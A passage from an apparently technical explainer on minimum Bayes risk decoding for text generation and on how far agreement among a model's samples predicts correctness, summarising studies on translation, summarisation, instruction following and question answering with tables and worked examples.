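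Eikema and colleagues also tested ordinary prompts, drawing 30 samples for each and selecting one with BERTScore. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, an automatic judge gave the selected responses a 76.3% win rate against GPT-4o's. Making the utility ignore pairs below a similarity threshold raised the win rate to 90.0%, or 11 more conversations. The same change slightly lowered the win rate in the multi-turn test, and the best of three modified utilities added only half a point on AlpacaEval, a larger set of instructions.

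If the standard method did worse because it chose compromises between clusters, the modified versions should have helped most when the samples varied most. Eikema and colleagues looked for this pattern but found no clear trend. The gain on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that these compromises made the standard method worse.

Other tests of instruction following don't show a simple loss of quality. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, drew 30 responses per prompt from each of five Llama models and compared several utilities. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding. AlpacaEval 2.0 results are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4, and MT-Bench results are scores out of 10.

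| Utility | AlpacaEval 2.0, percentage points | MT-Bench, score |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| Embedding similarity | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Prometheus, a language model judge | +3.62 | +0.28 |

ROUGE-1 and BERTScore improved the AlpacaEval results for all five models, so an automatic judge generally rated the central responses higher. Embedding similarity worsened the results, and a preference for short texts doesn't explain this because it usually selected longer ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that embeddings don't capture small differences between responses with similar meanings.

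Prometheus gave the largest improvements on writing tasks, including creative writing, where generic text should be a particular problem. However, Prometheus reads the prompt and grades each response using another response as a reference answer. Its score is partly a judgement of quality, so the response with the highest average score isn't necessarily the most typical.

The test also gave MBR selection little opportunity to remove unusual details, because Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes responses more alike. They compared the results with greedy decoding rather than with a random sample from the same set. A judge's overall preference also doesn't show how specific a response is.

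### Bad samples lose for the same reason

A text that has little in common with the others gets a low average score, so MBR selection removes many errors as well as unusual details. Müller and Sennrich trained a translation system on medical texts and tested it on other subjects, where such systems sometimes produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source text. MBR selection returned fewer of these sentences than beam search or single samples did. Its overall translation scores were better than those of beam search in two of the four unfamiliar subjects.

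In another experiment, the training data included examples in which the translation was a copy of the original sentence. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, roughly half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with below 10% of the outputs chosen by MBR selection. An individual copy could be very probable, but it was unlike most of the other samples.

There is similar evidence from summarisation. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared candidate summaries of news articles with 64 other samples, using a utility based on whether one text entails or contradicts another. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, selection raised the average score on FIZZ, an automatic check of a summary against its article, from 39.4 to 47.3, even though the selection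 step never used the article. Part of the gain could come from blandness, since a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

The benefit depended on how the candidates were generated. When they came from a form of beam search that encourages variety, selection lowered the FIZZ score from 68.4 to 60.6. Human raters preferred summaries from Soetedjo and colleagues' full system, but that system also checks each candidate against the article, so the preference can't be attributed to consensus alone.

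This protection works only while the bad outputs are rare or different from one another. If most of the samples had been copies of the original sentence, a copy would have been selected because it was the most similar to the other samples. An accurate translation that shared few words with the rest would have been rejected.

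## Choosing the similarity measure and the samples to compare against

Changing the utility or the comparison samples can change which candidate MBR selection returns. Bland, padded or factually inaccurate results can therefore often be improved without retraining the model.

### Precision, recall and length

In the architect example, the text that mentioned only her library scored highest under F1, while the three texts with an extra detail tied for first under recall. The tie-breaking rule therefore decides which detail the reader sees.

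Suppose a fifth sample contains all three details and also falsely claims that the architect designed the opera house. The table shows each text's average score against the other four. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall.

| Candidate | Precision | F1 | F2 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library only | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.425 |
| Library and one detail (each of three) | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
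| Library, all three details and a false claim | 0.350 | 0.512 | 0.716 | 1.000 |

Precision and F1 still select the bare text. F2 and recall select the longest text, which includes the false claim, because it covers everything in the other samples. None of the four measures selects a text with one true detail. The choice of weighting therefore depends on whether an omission or a false claim would do more harm.

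Embedding similarity offers no such control, and it can be almost the same for two texts that differ only in a date. Results also vary between embedding models. Wu and colleagues tried three of them as utilities for two Llama 2 models. They changed the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by −1.45, −0.50 and +1.60 percentage points compared with greedy decoding. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, raised it by 2.00 points.

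### What a learned metric fails to penalise

Researchers train learned metrics to predict human ratings of translations, so they can recognise a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. They can also miss serious errors. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR selection to find errors that COMET misses. For translation between German and English, they sampled 100 translations of each sentence and selected one with each of several utilities.

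In one example, a musician named Green left a band in 1970, but the translation selected with COMET gave the year as 1980. In another, the selected translation misspelled the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". Amrhein and Sennrich noticed several cases like these in which most of the 100 samples had the right number or name.

To measure how often this happened, they compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source. The first two columns of results show the F1 score for matching numbers, in per cent. The last column shows the share of numbers that were wrong, after a manual check to exclude false alarms.

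| Method | German–English | English–German | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | Not checked |
| MBR, BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 4.4% |
| MBR, chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR, COMET (2020 version) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 7.2% |
| MBR, COMET (2021 version) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 16.6% |

They then made small changes to a human translation and measured how far its average COMET score fell, using the same 100 comparison samples each time. Changing a number lowered the score by an average of 0.037, a name by 0.068, and an ordinary noun by 0.232. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore win if the rest of its wording is even slightly closer to the other samples. The drops were larger when they used human translations for comparison, but changing a number still lowered the score least and changing a noun lowered it most, so poor samples don't fully explain the differences.

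Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers or names to the original 640,000 and lowered the altered examples' scores. With the largest reduction they tried, the F1 score for numbers rose to 92.7% for German–English and 90.2% for English–German, but stayed below BLEU's in both directions. The tests covered one metric and one pair of languages, and newer metrics may have different weaknesses.

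### Selecting with one metric and judging with another

Scoring the selected texts with the same metric that selected them exaggerates the improvement. A common precaution is to judge them with a different metric, but Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) that this isn't enough if the two metrics are similar.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 translations of each sentence. Selecting among them with MetricX, a learned metric, raised the average score on XCOMET-XXL, another learned metric, from 82.3 with greedy decoding to 85.5. But it lowered chrF, which measures character overlap, from 57.2 to 50.3. The selected translations could be better paraphrases, or the two learned metrics could share a bias.

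Kovacs and colleagues asked human raters to mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The raters generally found translations selected with a single metric no better than those from greedy decoding. For Chinese–English, they judged the MetricX selections significantly worse, although other learned metrics had scored them higher.

The types of error also changed. On Chinese user reviews, selecting with MetricX reduced the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one case, a seller said that an item had not shipped yet and could go out that afternoon, but selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a translation in which the seller didn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that comparing candidates only with other samples, not with the source, rewards any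 fluent mistake that many samples share.

Combining metrics worked better. Their method ranks the candidates separately with each metric and selects the one with the best average rank. The best combination had significantly fewer errors than greedy decoding overall, and the fewest of any system in five of the six language pairs. With 128 candidates and 128 samples, each metric that compares the two needs about 16,000 comparisons per sentence. The combination also included metrics that score candidates against the source sentence, so the gain doesn't come from consensus alone.

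These findings conflict with earlier human evaluations, in which selecting with a single metric beat greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues think newer models may already be so fluent that there is less to gain. They had only one person rate each translation, so they could not measure how much raters would have disagreed.

### Temperature, truncation and the number of samples

The comparison samples determine how common each detail appears to be. Suppose a model mentions a prize if it draws one of two possible tokens, which has a probability of 40%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowers that probability to 31%. In the earlier F1 example, a detail had to appear in more than about a third of the other samples for a text containing it to beat a bare text, so the lower temperature could remove the prize from the selected output.

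Raising the temperature has the opposite effect on minority details but also produces more mistakes. When Wu and colleagues varied the temperature for Llama-2-70B, using the Prometheus judge as the utility, the win rate rose at first and then dropped quickly above 1.0. The win rate also rose with the number of candidates, but levelled off at around 20.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Epsilon sampling, for example, never draws a token whose probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, a correct surname whose first token has a probability of 0.01 can't appear in any sample. Truncation removes many errors in the same way, so it is more useful for generating candidates than for measuring how varied the model's outputs really are.

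The candidates and comparison samples can therefore come from different sampling methods. A candidate has to be good enough to return, while a comparison sample only has to help estimate how good each candidate is. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, analyse what makes this estimate accurate. For one candidate, let û be its quality according to humans, uⱼ its utility when compared with sample j, and ū the average of those utilities. Then

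$$(\hat{u}-\bar{u})^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\hat{u}-u_j)^2}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\bar{u}-u_j)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

The left side is the squared error of the average. Suppose a candidate's true quality is 0.7. If two comparisons estimate it as 0.5 and 0.9, bias and diversity are both 0.04, and the error is zero because the two mistakes cancel. If both comparisons give 0.5, bias is still 0.04 but diversity is zero, so the error is 0.04.

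More diversity doesn't always help, because it can also increase the bias. With scores of 0.3 and 0.7, diversity is again 0.04, but bias is 0.08, so the error is still 0.04. Squared error can't be negative, so diversity can never exceed bias. As the individual comparisons become more accurate, diversity has less error to correct.

Kamigaito and colleagues also prove that adding samples does not guarantee a better choice, since new samples may repeat information from earlier ones. If the samples are independent once the correct output is fixed, more of them can't reduce the available information, but each adds less than the one before, which matches the usual pattern of gains that level off.

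Experiments testing the theory covered translation, summarisation and image captioning. In the main experiments, the candidates came from epsilon sampling, while the comparison samples came from five methods. No method was best for every task. Ordinary sampling without truncation had the highest bias on all but one dataset, yet it sometimes gave the best results because its scores were more diverse. Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, usually had the lowest bias but gained less from diversity.

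The benefit of extra comparison samples varied too. With untruncated sampling, going from 4 to 64 comparison samples raised the score from 42.9 to 48.6 on NoCaps, an image captioning dataset, but only from 85.7 to 85.9 on English–German translation. Using eight copies of the metric, trained from different random starting points, added another 0.4 points on NoCaps and 0.2 on translation.

Kamigaito and colleagues used the same kind of metric to select outputs and to score them, so these gains may partly reflect the bias that Kovacs and colleagues describe. The theory also concerns errors in estimated quality, which don't always cause errors in selection. If every candidate's score is too high by the same amount, the best candidate still has the highest score.

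Comparison samples can also come from several trained versions of a model. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* and found that performance was highly correlated with how much the versions' predictions differed. Four versions with ten samples each require 1,600 comparisons if all the samples are pooled, or 400 if samples are compared only within each version.

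### Selecting within clusters

When samples fall into separate groups, one remedy for compromises is to find the groups first and then pick the most central text in each. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, do both in one step with k-medoids MBR. It chooses a set H of k candidates so that every sample has a close match in the set:

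$$\hat{H} = \arg\max_{H \subseteq C,\ |H|=k}\ \sum_{r \in R}\ \max_{h \in H} U(h,r)$$

With k = 1, this is ordinary MBR selection. In the example of the seven explanations of a company's failure, three blamed debts, three blamed a competitor and one hedged between them. With k = 2 and F1 over causes, choosing one debt explanation and one competitor explanation gives a total of 6.67, while choosing the hedge and either of the others gives 6. The method returns the two definite explanations, whereas ordinary MBR selection returned the hedge. A system that can show only one explanation could return the centre of the larger cluster, although here the two groups are the same size.

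Clustering helps less with generic text. For the four original texts about the architect, clustering with k = 2 returns the bare text and one of the three longer ones, because the bare text is still the closest match for the other two longer texts.

The user also has to choose k in advance. Finding the exact best set soon becomes impractical, so Jinnai and colleagues use an approximate search. The search adds computation to ordinary MBR selection, because the method still compares every pair of texts. In their tests, they drew 128 samples per input, with up to 1,000 inputs per dataset, and returned 4, 8 or 12 translations. Overall, k-medoids MBR balanced quality and variety better than ordinary sampling or diverse beam search, which penalises similar outputs.

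### Returning several different outputs

Returning the k highest-scoring candidates doesn't produce much variety, because the texts nearest the centre resemble each other. In translation, Jinnai and colleagues often got near-duplicates this way. Their second method, diverse MBR, subtracts a penalty for similarity within the set:

$$\hat{H} = \arg\max_{H \subseteq C,\ |H|=k}\ \sum_{h \in H}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r \in R}U(h,r) - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{h' \in H,\ h' \ne h}U(h,h')\right]$$

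A larger λ gives more weight to variety. For the architect texts with k = 2, the best set contains the bare text when λ is below 0.5 and two detailed texts when λ is above 0.5.

In practice, though, the bare text stays in the set. The published algorithm adds one candidate at a time and has nothing to penalise when it picks the first, so its first choice is always the ordinary MBR winner, however large λ is. Anyone using this method to avoid bland text should also look at the later choices.

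On German–English translation, Jinnai and colleagues selected four outputs from 128 samples. Diverse MBR's outputs varied more than those from diverse beam search at the same average BLEU score. Raising the penalty above 10 no longer increased variety in diverse beam search, while variety in diverse MBR kept increasing as λ rose to 2, the highest value tested. Diverse MBR took roughly two to four times as long as diverse beam search.

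The best output in each set also scored higher than the best in a set from ordinary MBR selection. Finding that output required a human reference translation, so in normal use a person or another method would have to choose it.

### Using a language model as the utility

A language model judge such as Prometheus, which Wu and colleagues used, can also take the prompt x into account:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r \in R} J(x,y,r)$$

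where J is the judge's score for candidate y, with sample r as the reference answer. Prometheus gave scores from 1 to 5 using a rubric that mentions accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. This can offset the pull towards bland text, because a detailed candidate can score well even when the reference lacks the same details.

With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, scoring each candidate using other samples as references raised MT-Bench scores by an average of 0.41 points over greedy decoding, compared with only 0.06 when the same judge used no reference. All six judges did better with references. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reference makes judging easier and that averaging many scores reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes.

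Some judging instructions may still reward typical answers. The prompt for the Llama 3 judges described each reference as a human expert's work and included the instruction that a good answer "should share the content and style of the reference answer". Comparing candidates with references is also not always necessary. Starling, a separately trained reward model, scored each candidate on its own and gained 0.34 points, slightly more than the 0.28 points Prometheus gained with references.

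Prometheus selected somewhat longer responses than greedy decoding produced. Length alone doesn't explain its advantage, since always choosing the longest candidate lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 3.5 points. The share of distinct words in the selected responses hardly changed. GPT-4o graded the benchmark responses, so the results reflect another automatic judge's preferences.

The main drawback is the number of judge calls. Comparing each of 30 candidates with the other 29 takes 870 calls per prompt, while scoring them individually takes 30. Using 20 candidates, where the gains levelled off, reduces the comparisons to 380.

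### Checking a finished system

The simplest way to check for blandness is to save all the samples and compare the selected output with the unselected ones for the same prompt. Comparing the selected output with greedy decoding or human writing would mix the effect of selection with other differences.

The first check is the length of the selected output minus the average length of the unselected samples for the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. A consistent gap shows that the utility favours short or long texts, but not whether any information is missing.

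The next step is to count the names and numbers. Fewer of them in the selected outputs suggests that selection is dropping details. If the counts are similar but the selected outputs have more wrong names or numbers, the utility may not penalise such errors enough. For translations and summaries, software can compare the names and numbers with the source, as Amrhein and Sennrich did. Their number check wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, for example when a translation changed "3 pm" to "15:00", so someone should read the flagged errors.

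Finally, the selected and unselected outputs can be compared by splitting each one into separate claims, merging those with the same meaning and counting the distinct claims that remain. Suppose the selected outputs average six claims and the unselected outputs nine. The next step is to check a random sample of the claims that appear only in unselected outputs. If most are false, selection is removing errors, and a utility that favours recall would bring them back. If most are true and useful, it is worth testing a utility that gives more weight to recall or a judge that rewards detail.

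Amrhein and Sennrich's sensitivity test can also help before anyone changes the utility. It involves altering one date, name or claim in a good candidate and recalculating its average score against the same comparison samples. If the score barely changes, adding more samples is unlikely to prevent errors in that kind of detail.

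## Reading agreement within one model as a sign of truth

If a model gives the same answer in nine of ten samples, the 90% agreement is a rough estimate of how often the model gives that answer, with a standard 95% interval from about 56% to almost 100%. With 45 of 50 samples, the interval narrows to between 78% and 97%. The agreement rate is not the probability that the answer is correct. To estimate that probability, the user has to check how often answers with similar agreement are right on similar questions.

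In some settings, the share of a model's samples that agree on an answer matches how often that answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, grouping the sampled answers by meaning. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, so when about 70% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time.

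Their explanation is that correcting poor calibration is an easy way for a model to predict text better. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it had 70% agreement, it could reduce its training loss by giving its most common answers slightly less probability in such cases. Training should make this correction if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. That is hard when the answer depends on reasoning it has yet to write, and chain-of-thought prompts did break calibration in their tests. So did instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, part of the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Self-consistency with an assistant model usually involves both chain-of-thought prompts and this kind of tuning.

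### How often high agreement is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measures how well agreement predicts correctness for assistant models on hard questions. In the study, 53 students on a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For each question, a student drew a batch of 50 samples at temperature 1.0. Several students often ran the same question, so the 265,000 samples form 5,300 batches on 394 questions.

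Ding used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each batch's agreement with whether its majority answer was correct. The correlation is 0 if batches with correct and incorrect majority answers have the same average rank by agreement, and it rises as the correct ones rank higher. Across all the groups of batches, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows four of the setups, and its first three columns of figures are for GPQA.

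| Model | Majority correct | At least 80% agreement | Wrong at that agreement | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA batches, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Complete agreement was only somewhat more reliable. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data and found 227 GPQA batches in which all 50 GPT-4.1 samples gave the same answer. That answer was right in 59% of those batches. Unanimous answers from GPT-4.1 mini without chain of thought were right 74% of the time.

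Ding didn't test GPT-4.1 with chain-of-thought prompts. For mini, adding them reduced the error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28% on the same questions, so they might also have lowered GPT-4.1's 48%. A few GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys, which would inflate the error rates. The students didn't record which version of each model they used, so Ding reran 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (89% against 82%), with the same accuracy. These are 2025 models without built-in reasoning, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

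Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the same data, stopping once the samples clearly agreed cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 and left the error rate at about 60%. High agreement is good evidence that more samples won't change the winning answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Agreement within one model was a poor guide to which model should answer. When a cheaper model answered first and passed low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1, the majority answer was correct on at most 36% of GPQA questions, compared with 40% when mini answered every question. Bahuguna also used agreement to decide which questions needed a larger vote, but this did not improve accuracy.

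### Answer format, option order and model size

The same level of agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when there are more possible answers. Three random guesses all match one time in 16 on a four-option question, but only one time in a million when the guesses are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Accordingly, agreement in Ding's data was a better guide to correctness on AIME than on GPQA for every model.

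A high-agreement AIME answer can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that in the fifth of GPT-4.1's AIME batches with the most agreement, 42% of the majority answers were correct. That is much better than the 12% accuracy of a single sample, but most of the answers were still wrong because the questions were so hard for the model. With GPT-4.1 mini and chain-of-thought prompts, single samples were correct 38% of the time, and majority answers in the top fifth were correct 83% of the time.

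On multiple-choice questions, samples can also agree because the model favours or avoids certain positions. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. After shuffling, majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, although the margins of error are wide. The majority chose the same option text in every order on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D about 15% of the time, instead of the expected 25%, whatever text was there.

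If every sample lists the options in the same order, a model's tendency to favor certain positions affects all the samples and raises agreement. Shuffling the options separately for each sample, then counting votes by option text, makes this tendency show up as disagreement.

High agreement was no more reliable in the larger model than in the smaller one. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6, the middle model, was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions. But Haiku 4.5, the smallest, was wrong on 43%, so the error rate doesn't consistently rise with size. Opus and Sonnet differed in overall accuracy by only about two questions. An agreement threshold that works for one model may therefore be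 too loose or too strict for another.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Complete agreement on a wrong answer is the worst case for anyone who uses agreement to find mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and every sample had the same meaning as that answer, judged by entailment in both directions.

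They counted these errors on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, for nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Agreement is therefore less useful for catching the errors that larger models still make. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones per 100 questions, and a larger model makes 8 and 10. Resampling cannot reveal 56% of the larger model's errors, compared with 25% of the small model's.

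Tan and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to test methods of detecting errors, as Farquhar and colleagues had done for semantic entropy. For agreement, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have agreement of 100%, 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 90% and 50%. The right answer is higher in four of the six pairs, lower in one and tied in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher agreement than every wrong one.

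For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse.

This collapse follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues defined the errors. They picked errors on which every sample agreed, so the entropy of those errors had to be close to zero, while some of the right answers varied. The result shows that resampling can't catch these errors, but the 0.46 doesn't measure how well resampling works on a normal mixture of errors.

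One method that doesn't compare samples trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations, using answers already marked right or wrong. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors. Adding a second model's activations raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.81 to 0.93. The method can therefore detect some self-consistent errors, but it needs labelled data and access to the models' internals.

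AUROC also measures only how well a score ranks answers, so a high value doesn't mean the top-ranked answers are reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4.1 nano on AIME, but the majority answer was right in only 59% of the batches with the most agreement.

### Fixed preferences and further dependence

Independent samples often agree on a wrong answer if the model has a fixed bias toward it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such biases alone could explain the agreement in batches where the majority was wrong.

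1. They set aside one batch with a wrong majority answer.
2. From the other batches on the same question, they estimated how often the model gave the right answer and each wrong one.
3. They simulated many batches of independent samples with those probabilities and kept the ones with a wrong majority.
4. They compared the agreement in the simulated batches with the agreement in the real ones.

Averaged over all the questions in a setup, the result is

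$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated wrong batches}}{\text{average agreement in real wrong batches}}$$

A φ of 1 means fixed preferences explain all of the agreement, and a lower value means the real samples agreed more than independent samples with those preferences would.

This can happen when the preference changes from batch to batch. Suppose half the students' prompts lead a model to answer 12 every time, the other half lead it to answer 15 every time, and both answers are wrong. The pooled answers are split evenly between 12 and 15, so simulated batches have only slightly more than 50% agreement, while every real batch has 100%.

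In Ding's data, φ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues then ran five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families on both benchmarks, with four batches of 32 samples per question. φ was between 1.00 and 1.06 for all ten pairs of model and benchmark. Simulations showed that the values above 1 arise because each preference is estimated from only three other batches.

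The data can't show whether GPT-4.1's samples depend on one another in a way that the open models' samples don't, because the model and the collection procedure changed together. All the GPT-4.1 batches came from many students who wrote their own prompts, while all the open-weight batches came from one fixed procedure with one prompt. Any difference between the two sets could therefore come from the model, the procedure or both.

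When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences in their simulation vary between batches, the simulation produced more agreement than the real AIME data, with ratios from 1.4 to 2.1. Varying prompts could therefore account for the whole gap, although this doesn't prove that they did. Running GPT-4.1 with a single fixed prompt would test this directly.

If a model's preference depends on how the prompt is worded, sampling with several wordings may reveal disagreement. Even a φ of 1 does not explain why the model prefers the wrong answer.

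### Why a model repeats a wrong answer

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors could come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later training introduces, but they didn't test either explanation. Other experiments give partial evidence for several causes, and a single error can have more than one cause.

A model trained to predict text will learn the popular falsehoods in it. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested a closely related cause of error by planting false patterns in training data, such as a link between certain family names and personal attributes. The stronger the link, the less accurately models of all sizes answered questions. The models made these errors consistently and confidently, so methods that use uncertainty to detect errors missed them. This is good evidence that patterns in training text can cause repeated errors,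 but it doesn't show how many errors in ordinary models arise this way.

The evidence for misread questions is weaker. If a model misunderstands a prompt in the same way each time, every sample will answer the wrong question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that a question's wording affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. In Ding's data, two batches of GPT-4.1 mini samples on the same GPQA question had different majority answers 40% of the time. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one batch agreed, the other batch had a different majority answer 17% of the time. The paired batches came from different students with their own prompts, so near-complete agreement may hold for only one wording. But different wording can change an answer without causing a misreading, and none of these experiments tested for misreading directly.

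Ding's shuffling experiment is direct evidence for position habits on multiple-choice questions. But these habits can't explain why wrong answers matched more often when reasoning was on in Althoubi's tests, because the weights and prompts stayed the same. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so comparing different problems wasn't the only cause.

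The most varied evidence concerns post-training, the stages after a base model has learned to predict text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised calibration error by 13.1%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce random answers with specified probabilities and measured the distance between the results and the target, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.20 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. A version trained further on non-instruction data scored 0.17, so extra training alone wasn't the cause. In the OLMo-2 models, the distance grew at every stage of post-training.

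Ding suggests that this kind of narrowing could explain GPT-4.1's high agreement, but does not test this. Narrowing makes right answers more consistent as well as wrong ones, so when a model repeats nearly all its answers, agreement does little to help the user tell which are right.

### Filtering instead of voting

Agreement can still be useful for deciding which answers to accept. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this with agents, models that could search for documents and read them before submitting an answer. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one document.

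The table compares one run with a majority vote over three runs, and with a filter that answers only when all three agree.

| Model | One run | Vote over three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

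Voting gained at most two percentage points. Filtering gained between 6 and 14 for three of the models, but only about one for Gemini.

These gains aren't directly comparable, because voting answers every question and the filter skips those where the answers disagree. Out of 100 questions, a single GPT-5 run gets about 80 right and 20 wrong. The filter answers 55, getting about 48 or 49 right and 6 or 7 wrong, and leaves 45 unanswered. This helps if a person can handle the other 45 or if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but not if the model must answer every question.

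Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, which can send a whole run in the wrong direction. If most runs make the same mistake, they agree on the same wrong answer. This is plausible, but Mehta didn't correct early searches to see whether the final answers improved.

Repeated errors also limit what a filter can do. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, a model followed at most two different sequences of actions over ten runs, yet its majority answer was wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which may be why Llama gained most from voting. However, on the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were right but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

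Agreement between runs was better at detecting wrong answers than the models' stated confidence. For the three models in that comparison, measures of consistency between runs had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, and stated confidence had 0.48 to 0.55. In Ding's smaller comparison on GPQA, agreement also correlated slightly more strongly with correctness than stated confidence did, but the difference could have been due to chance.

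Mehta points out that the filter needs no labelled data, since the user only checks whether three runs agree. But without labelled data, the user can't tell whether 88% of the accepted answers will be correct, as with GPT-5, or 73%, as with Gemini.

### Calibrating agreement on a labelled set

A few hundred questions with known answers are enough for a useful estimate. The procedure is simple:

1. Collect questions at random from the task itself. A public benchmark may have a different mix of easy and hard ones.
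2. Run them with the same model version, prompt, temperature, number of samples and grouping rule as the real system.
3. Record the agreement for each question and whether the winning answer is correct.
4. Put the questions into a few groups by agreement and calculate the accuracy of each group, with a margin of error.

The table shows invented results for 200 questions with ten samples each.

| Samples that agree | Questions | Average agreement | Correct | 95% interval |
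|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 80 | 100% | 85% | 76–91% |
| 7 to 9 | 60 | 80% | 65% | 52–76% |
| 6 or fewer | 60 | 50% | 35% | 24–48% |

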